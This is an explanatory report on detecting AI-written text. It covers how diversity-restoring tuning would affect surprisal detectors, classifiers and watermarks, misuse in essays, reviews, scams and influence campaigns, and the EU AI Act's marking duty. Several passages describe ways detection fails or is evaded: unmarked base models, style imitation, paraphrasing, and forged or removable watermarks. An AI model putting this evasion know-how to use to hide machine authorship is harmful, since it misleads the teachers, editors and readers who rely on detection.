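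Anand and colleagues offer another reason to doubt that variety alone would make text harder to detect. They measured the length of word sequences that matched a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five genres, the matches were longest in human continuations, shorter in base models' and shortest in tuned models'. Tuning had moved the models away from phrases that people use, and training that merely rewarded unusual wording could move them further away.

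Limited direct evidence also suggests that less formulaic writing can remain easy to detect. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, sent 18 texts from six models to Pangram. The models ranged from among the most formulaic to among the least, but Pangram labelled all 18 texts 100% machine-written. Eighteen texts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but a strong link between formulaic writing and Pangram's score would probably have shown up.

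Range of style seems to matter more. In Epoch AI's test, commercial detectors missed far more texts when assistants imitated particular authors. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations, including 16 of 33 in scientific writing, and 5% each of Claude's and GPT-5.5's. Originality.ai did worst on GPT-5.5, missing 27% of its imitations. These were ordinary assistants responding to a prompt. A model trained to adapt closely to examples, as Sorensen and colleagues' models are, might imitate better, though nobody has tested that either.

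### Does useful tuning have to leave a trace?

Xu and colleagues leave open whether tuning inevitably leaves traces that detectors can find, or whether better training could avoid them. Pangram argues in *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) that the traces will last, and treats detection as identifying an author. However capable a model becomes, the company says, it is "still a single author making decisions", and tuning constrains those decisions because an assistant has to be helpful, clear and readable. Models also produce so much text that detector developers have plenty of examples to learn from. In a later explanation of its product, Pangram adds that preferences ingrained in training are very hard to suppress.

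Pangram sells detection, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but independent evidence also supports the idea that each developer's models have a recognisable style. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked language models to work out who had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Argon almost perfectly identified which of the three biggest labs a text came from. They found it harder to name the exact model, and their accuracy depended on how long that model had been public. They also attributed text from some new open-weight models to Anthropic or OpenAI, which would make sense if those models had learned from Claude's or ChatGPT's output.

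So far, removing familiar habits hasn't made assistants' writing indistinguishable from people's. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra used well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers did. It used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and avoiding a habit too thoroughly can itself distinguish a model from people. However, GPT-6 Astra described what things are *not* at 12 times the human rate, and Claude made comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" at 82 times the human rate.

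Base models are the best counterexample to Pangram's single-author argument. A base model is also one trained system with fixed weights, yet Pangram missed nearly all of Llama-3-8B's base text in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. A detector can evidently miss a single system's text if it wasn't built to recognize that system's patterns. A detector with suitable examples can do much better, as Basani and Chen's did on OLMo's base text. Pangram's argument is therefore stronger for models whose output the detector's developer has studied.

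Making answers more useful might leave only a small statistical trace, as a simple form of tuning shows. Suppose a base model writes 16 answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. No answer can become more than 16 times as likely as it was under the base model, because it must be among the 16 to be chosen. Its log-probability therefore rises by at most 4 bits, or 0.02 bits per token for a 200-token answer. Even keeping the best of 1,000 would add at most 10 bits.

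Anyone who knew the reward exactly could still detect the selection. The best of 16 answers beats a fresh, unselected one 16 times out of 17, so the reward would separate the two with an AUROC of 0.94. In this sense, tuning that works always leaves a trace, since its purpose is to make some answers more likely. The nature of that trace depends on the reward. If the reward measured only accuracy and clarity, good human writers would score highly too, and a detector based on it would mostly separate good answers from bad ones.

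Besides selecting good answers, current tuning teaches a model the habits of the people or models that wrote the example answers, and it rewards the wording that raters prefer. Making a model useful doesn't by itself require either effect, and the uneven results of Anand and colleagues' intervention suggest that the traces these effects leave in the text depend on how the model is trained.

Mahapatra disputes that tuning causes the style. He counted 24 features, such as headings and stock phrases, in the output of four base models and their tuned versions. He found no statistically significant difference between the base and tuned models in how far they departed from human frequencies. But the average departure rose in three of the four pairs, by between 138% and 1,194%. In the pair with the largest rise, headings account for more than four-fifths of the tuned model's average. With so much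 variation between features, the test could easily miss a real effect.

His explanation for the style is more useful than the test. Assistants mostly write explanations, and human explanations also contain more headings and lists than human writing in general. Some of the style that seems to come from tuning may therefore come from the task. Comparing assistants' answers with human answers to the same questions, rather than with general web text, would remove the task's effect.

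Some detectable difference from base-model text seems inevitable, but the strong and widely shared style of current assistants does not. Still, nobody has yet shown that a competitive assistant can do without that style. In these experiments, the models that come closest to human wording are base models, models that may have lost their skills as assistants, and Spectrum-tuned models that follow precise instructions poorly.

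### Predicted effects on each tool

The table separates the three kinds of diversity, although a real training method would probably change more than one. Its entries are predictions.

| Tool | Variety between answers | Token entropy | Range of style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal detectors | Little change | Weaker, possibly reversed | Little change |
| Imprint detectors | Little change | Weaker if the model moves towards its base | Weaker |
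| Trained classifiers | Slightly weaker | Weaker until retrained | Weaker, and harder to retrain |
| Watermarks | Little change | Stronger | Little change |

**Surprisal detectors** would lose the most accuracy from higher token entropy. In the earlier example, where the scoring model's expectation was 3.0 bits per token, raising the tuned model's entropy from 1.5 bits to 2.0 would erase the difference if its divergence stayed the same. Raising it further would reverse the signal. In practice the loss may be small, because Binoculars already did poorly on late-2025 assistants. A wider range of style should matter less, since requests for unusual styles hardly affected Binoculars.

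**Imprint detectors** should give different results depending on how a model regains its variety. Spectrum Tuning applied to a base model avoids much of the ordinary tuning whose effects the imprint measures, so its text should have a low imprint. DivPO starts from a finished assistant and still uses a reward model to identify good answers, so its text should keep more of the assistant's style and have a higher imprint, even if its answers vary more.

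**Trained classifiers** would probably miss more text at first, because the new output would differ from their training examples. Even an ordinary change of model can have this effect. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) finds that detection of AI-rewritten abstracts collapses when a new generation of models replaces the one a detector learned from. The same happened with a much simpler detector that compares word frequencies in human and AI-written sentences, so a shift in vocabulary may explain much of the collapse.

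New examples should restore much of the loss, but a more varied model would require more of them. Variety between answers could also matter a little, even though a classifier sees one text at a time, because it learns from many texts and a narrow cluster is easier to learn. The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away* reports Max Spero's view that 100 arguments from a language model cluster in a narrow band, while human arguments are far more diverse. Spero also says the company has little insight into why its classifier makes its predictions, so it is uncertain how much the classifier relies on such content.

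**Watermarks** should be easier to detect if training for diversity makes the choice of individual words more varied. At the rates that Kuditipudi and colleagues measured for Alpaca and LLaMA, reliable detection would require less than half as much text if a tuned model recovered all of its base model's variety.

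## What would weaker detection mean for misuse?

Weaker detection would do the most harm where the text is the main evidence. A teacher may have little evidence besides the essay, while an AI company investigating a propaganda campaign can also look at who opened the accounts and what they asked the model to do.

### Essays, articles and peer review

Schools and universities run detectors on essays, which are usually long enough for the best commercial products to work well. When a detector misses a machine-generated essay, the student gets an undeserved mark. False flags can lead to misconduct cases against innocent students.

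Weaker detection would also make accusations less reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written, suppose the detection rate fell from 90% to 50% and the false positive rate stayed at 1%. The detector would flag 25 machine essays instead of 45, and would still flag nine or ten human ones. More than a quarter of its flags would then be wrong, up from about a sixth. A teacher can check a flag against drafts, the student's other work and a conversation about the essay, and this evidence depends much less on how a developer tuned the model.

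Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that the newsletter platform Substack has partnered with Pangram to let readers scan posts for machine-generated text. A false flag can damage a writer's reputation, and one critic called the arrangement "guilty until proven human". Even at the false positive rate that Pangram's makers report, four in 100,000, scanning 10 million human-written posts would produce 400 false flags.

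Researchers also use detectors to measure how common machine text is. A University of Maryland team ran Pangram on 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers and found AI text in more than 9% of them. Weaker detection would make such surveys underestimate AI use. If 10% of articles contained AI text and the detector caught 90% of those, it would flag about 9% of all articles. If it caught only 45%, it would flag about 4.5%, and AI use would seem to have halved.

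Editors and conference organisers who check whether peer reviews are machine-written already need trained classifiers, since Binoculars did no better than guessing on recent machine-written reviews. Wrongly flagging a review insults the volunteer who wrote it, and missing a machine-written one may let a model's judgement pass for an expert's. But an expert may have asked an assistant to polish their own criticisms, so whether a review engages with the paper is better evidence of its value than who chose the words.

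### Fake reviews and fraud

Shopping and travel sites have to judge reviews that are only a few sentences long, and even commercial classifiers make more mistakes on short text. Knowing who wrote the words also doesn't settle whether a review is fake, because an honest customer may ask an assistant for help and a paid reviewer can lie without one. Detection errors can remove real opinions or leave up fake reviews that mislead buyers.

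For a review site, purchase records and the timing of an account's posts are usually more relevant than whether the text seems machine-generated. The site can also combine the reviews from one account. If the statistical distance between human and machine reviews were halved, the site would need about four times as many reviews from that account to tell which kind they were, according to Chakraborty and colleagues' result.

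In fraud, the text is often a private message that only the victim sees. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes a "task scam" operation, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent senders. Labelling a message as machine-written would be a poor warning, because legitimate businesses send such messages too. Banks and messaging services have better evidence in the sender's account, the links and the request for money. A missed scam can cost someone their savings, while a false alarm may block a genuine message.

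OpenAI says that ChatGPT flags more scams than it helps commit. A chatbot can flag a scam by judging what the message asks for, without determining who or what wrote it. Models with more varied output would therefore do little to weaken the most useful defences against fraud.

### Two campaigns that OpenAI disrupted

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seemed to be the staff's own research, which a perfect text detector would have classified as human-written.

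The same operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting stories spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials issued denials. The fact-checkers had to establish that the claims were false, which a detector can't do.

Text detection might have helped more against the Iranian campaign. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, counting republications, in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles, so an editor with a good detector might have become suspicious before publication. But honest freelancers also use AI assistants to polish their English, so checking whether the journalist existed would have been a better test.

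OpenAI could see how the Russian and Iranian operators used ChatGPT. The Russian accounts seemed to use it mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Outside detectors had no access to those reports. OpenAI also found that placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than posting from fake social media accounts. For example, the Iranian operators' batches of machine-written comments drew few likes or replies.

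Machine-generated text can still give investigators their first lead. In one case, OpenAI started from AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a Russian operation promoting a supposed expert institute, whose website contained copied academic work.

These cases are a biased sample because OpenAI can find only campaigns that use its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that malicious users increasingly seemed to combine several models. If a campaign ran an open model on its own computers, no provider would have an account to ban, and investigators would have to rely more on the published text and how it spread.

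### Casual and determined users

Current detectors work best on text from people who don't try to evade them. In Epoch AI's test, commercial products caught almost all of the text that assistants wrote in response to plain requests. If developers trained assistants to vary their wording, more users might escape detection without trying.

Determined users can already use openly released base models. When someone runs one on their own computer, no provider marks the text it generates. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPTZero and Pangram missed nearly all of one base model's continuations.

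In a hypothetical example, casual users produce 900 of 1,000 machine-generated texts and determined users produce 100. A detector that catches 95% of the casual users' texts and 5% of the determined users' texts finds 860. If diversity-restoring training lowers the rate for casual users to 70% and leaves the other rate unchanged, the detector finds 635, and all 225 additional misses come from casual users.

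Weaker detection would mainly make evasion more convenient for determined users. Base models follow instructions poorly, so getting a usable text from one takes work. An assistant whose wording looked as human as a base model's would remove that work. It would also help people who want to hide their use of AI but won't go to much trouble. The effect on misuse depends heavily on the size of this second group, and there seems to be no good estimate of it.

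Some of the loss in detection would probably be temporary, because detector companies can collect text from a popular assistant as soon as it comes out and retrain their classifiers. They are less likely to have examples from an obscure open model. More varied wording would also make watermarks easier to find in text from assistants whose providers add them.

### The EU's duty to mark text

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make them detectable as artificial. A provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Text generated before August needs no mark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover,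 whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out which systems and outputs the duty covers. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. The official *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes measures that providers can adopt to show compliance.

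For most content, the Code requires two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Together, the two documents treat different kinds of text as follows:

| Output | Mark expected |
| --- | --- |
| Plain text longer than 200 tokens | Watermark |
| Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file | Watermark and signed metadata |
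| Very short plain text, under 200 tokens | None |
| Grammar correction, minor polishing, translation | None |
| Summaries, and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | As for newly generated text |
| Source code | None |

The exemptions cover much of the text in the cases above. Most product reviews, social media comments and scam messages are shorter than 200 tokens. A Russia-linked network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) used ChatGPT for translations and batches of short comments, neither of which would need a mark. Providers may mark exempt text anyway, as Anthropic does with Claude's translations.

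A student who uses AI for homework has no duty under the Act to disclose it, because the Commission counts this as personal use, but the provider must still mark the text. Providers may restrict a text watermark's detector to verified experts, including educational organisations, because its results can be misleading. A university could therefore get access to a detector that might be unavailable to an ordinary newsletter reader.

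The standard for reliability is less definite. Bontcheva and colleagues ask for low error rates without setting a maximum. Providers have to test how accuracy varies with the length and kind of text, so their results should show that watermarks are weaker on predictable text. They also have to test against paraphrasing and repeated translation, again only as far as is technically feasible. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, argues that a provider can comply by using a watermark that people can remove, because the law requires the state of the art rather than perfection. The duty also concerns the mark and its detection, so it doesn't seem to oblige a developer to train a model with more varied output just to make its text easier to watermark.

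Providers may add a detector that works without marks, but Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider such detectors mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. The results on base models and imitations are a good reason for caution, even though commercial classifiers have low error rates on ordinary assistant text.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had done so by the end of July 2026. The European Commission later listed 95 signatories for the section on marking and 192 for the section on visible labels. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the marking section. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI were not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duty, but they must show by other means that their marking is adequate.

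An editor with a suspicious article usually doesn't know which company's watermark to look for. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal that identifies the right detector.

### The gap for open weights

Open-source AI systems are not exempt from Article 50. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model and offers it in the EU has to mark the output. But the Commission's Guidelines distinguish an AI system from a model on its own, and a developer who releases only a model's weights has no marking duty under Article 50(2), though the Commission encourages such developers to build in marking.

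The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) listed the requirements for open-weight models among four parts of the Code's second draft that needed strengthening. In the final version, model-level marking is still optional for developers. Even a mandatory rule would be hard to make effective, because the watermarks in common use are part of the software that chooses each token, and people who run the weights with other software get unmarked text.

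Edwards expects ordinary people to accept marks that providers add automatically, while "the unscrupulous will evade them". If Edwards is right, Article 50(2) will mostly make casual use easier to trace. Casual use is also where diversity-restoring training would weaken classifiers most.

### Replacing a recognisable style

For text from hosted assistants, watermarks look like the best replacement for a recognisable style. They don't require a model to write formulaically, and the operator can choose the false positive rate in advance. However, they are limited by coverage, text length and paraphrasing, and they can be forged. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes experiments at ETH Zurich in which researchers put false watermarks on human text with a success rate of over 80%. The experiments predate Claude's watermark, but they show why a watermark shouldn't be the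 only evidence in an accusation.

Storing outputs would help detect paraphrased text, since Krishna and colleagues' search found most paraphrases. But under the Code, logging is optional and isn't sufficient by itself. The first draft had required it "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields. Providers that keep logs must limit how long they hold the data and give users control over what is logged. These rules protect privacy, but they may also let someone planning misuse keep their text out of the logs.

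Neither watermarks nor logs cover a base model on a private computer, so detector developers would need to train on base-model text. Basani and Chen's detector shows that this can work. But a classifier trained to recognise such human-looking text may wrongly flag more people. The classifier trained on GPT-2's output did so in Jabarian and Imas's test, although it was an old and fairly small model and a modern one might do much better. Developers should still report false positives separately for any base-text detector, because good results on assistant text don't show that it is safe to use.

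Verifying human authorship does not require recognising any particular model. A university can hold supervised exams or ask for a document's editing history, and a publisher can confirm that a contributor exists. Checking that contributors exist would have worked against the Iranian campaign's invented journalists even if the campaign had used an undetectable model. But someone can fake an editing history by typing out machine text, and honest writers have to give up time and privacy to prove they wrote their work.

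Developers could also keep their assistants recognisable on purpose. Schools and publishers could then keep using independent detectors without a secret key or access to a provider's records. This would work only if every major developer took part, because casual users could switch to a popular assistant that wrote more naturally. It would also do nothing about open base models.

### Uniform text and false accusations

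The strongest objection to keeping assistants recognisable is that it would harm honest users. If many people ask for a story or an argument and get nearly the same one, they lose ideas they might have used, and readers get less variety. Defenders of detection can reply that a recognisable style doesn't require repetitive content. The earlier example of the 1,000 plots suggests that developers could restore a good deal of variety between answers before they became much harder to detect.

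That reply is persuasive for plots and arguments but weaker for wording. A novelist or speechwriter may want a voice that doesn't sound like an assistant, and text from a model that can provide one will be harder for classifiers to detect. A watermark allows that freedom, but Edwards reports that some fiction writers fear Claude's mark will harm their reputations even if they used the model for only part of their work. She replies that the mark records only that Claude processed the text, and that what readers infer from it is a problem of social norms.

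False accusations are a more immediate harm. Defenders of detectors can point out that the best commercial ones flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages. They can add that abandoning detectors wouldn't end the accusations, because teachers and editors would still have suspicions, and unaided readers are only slightly better than chance at recognizing machine-generated text. Critics can reply that a teacher questions one student at a time, whereas a platform can apply the same mistaken rule to millions of posts. Edwards worries that automated moderation will come to treat a watermark, or even a missing one, as a sign that a text is deceptive or untrue. She cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which found that no major platform had begun to filter content by watermark.
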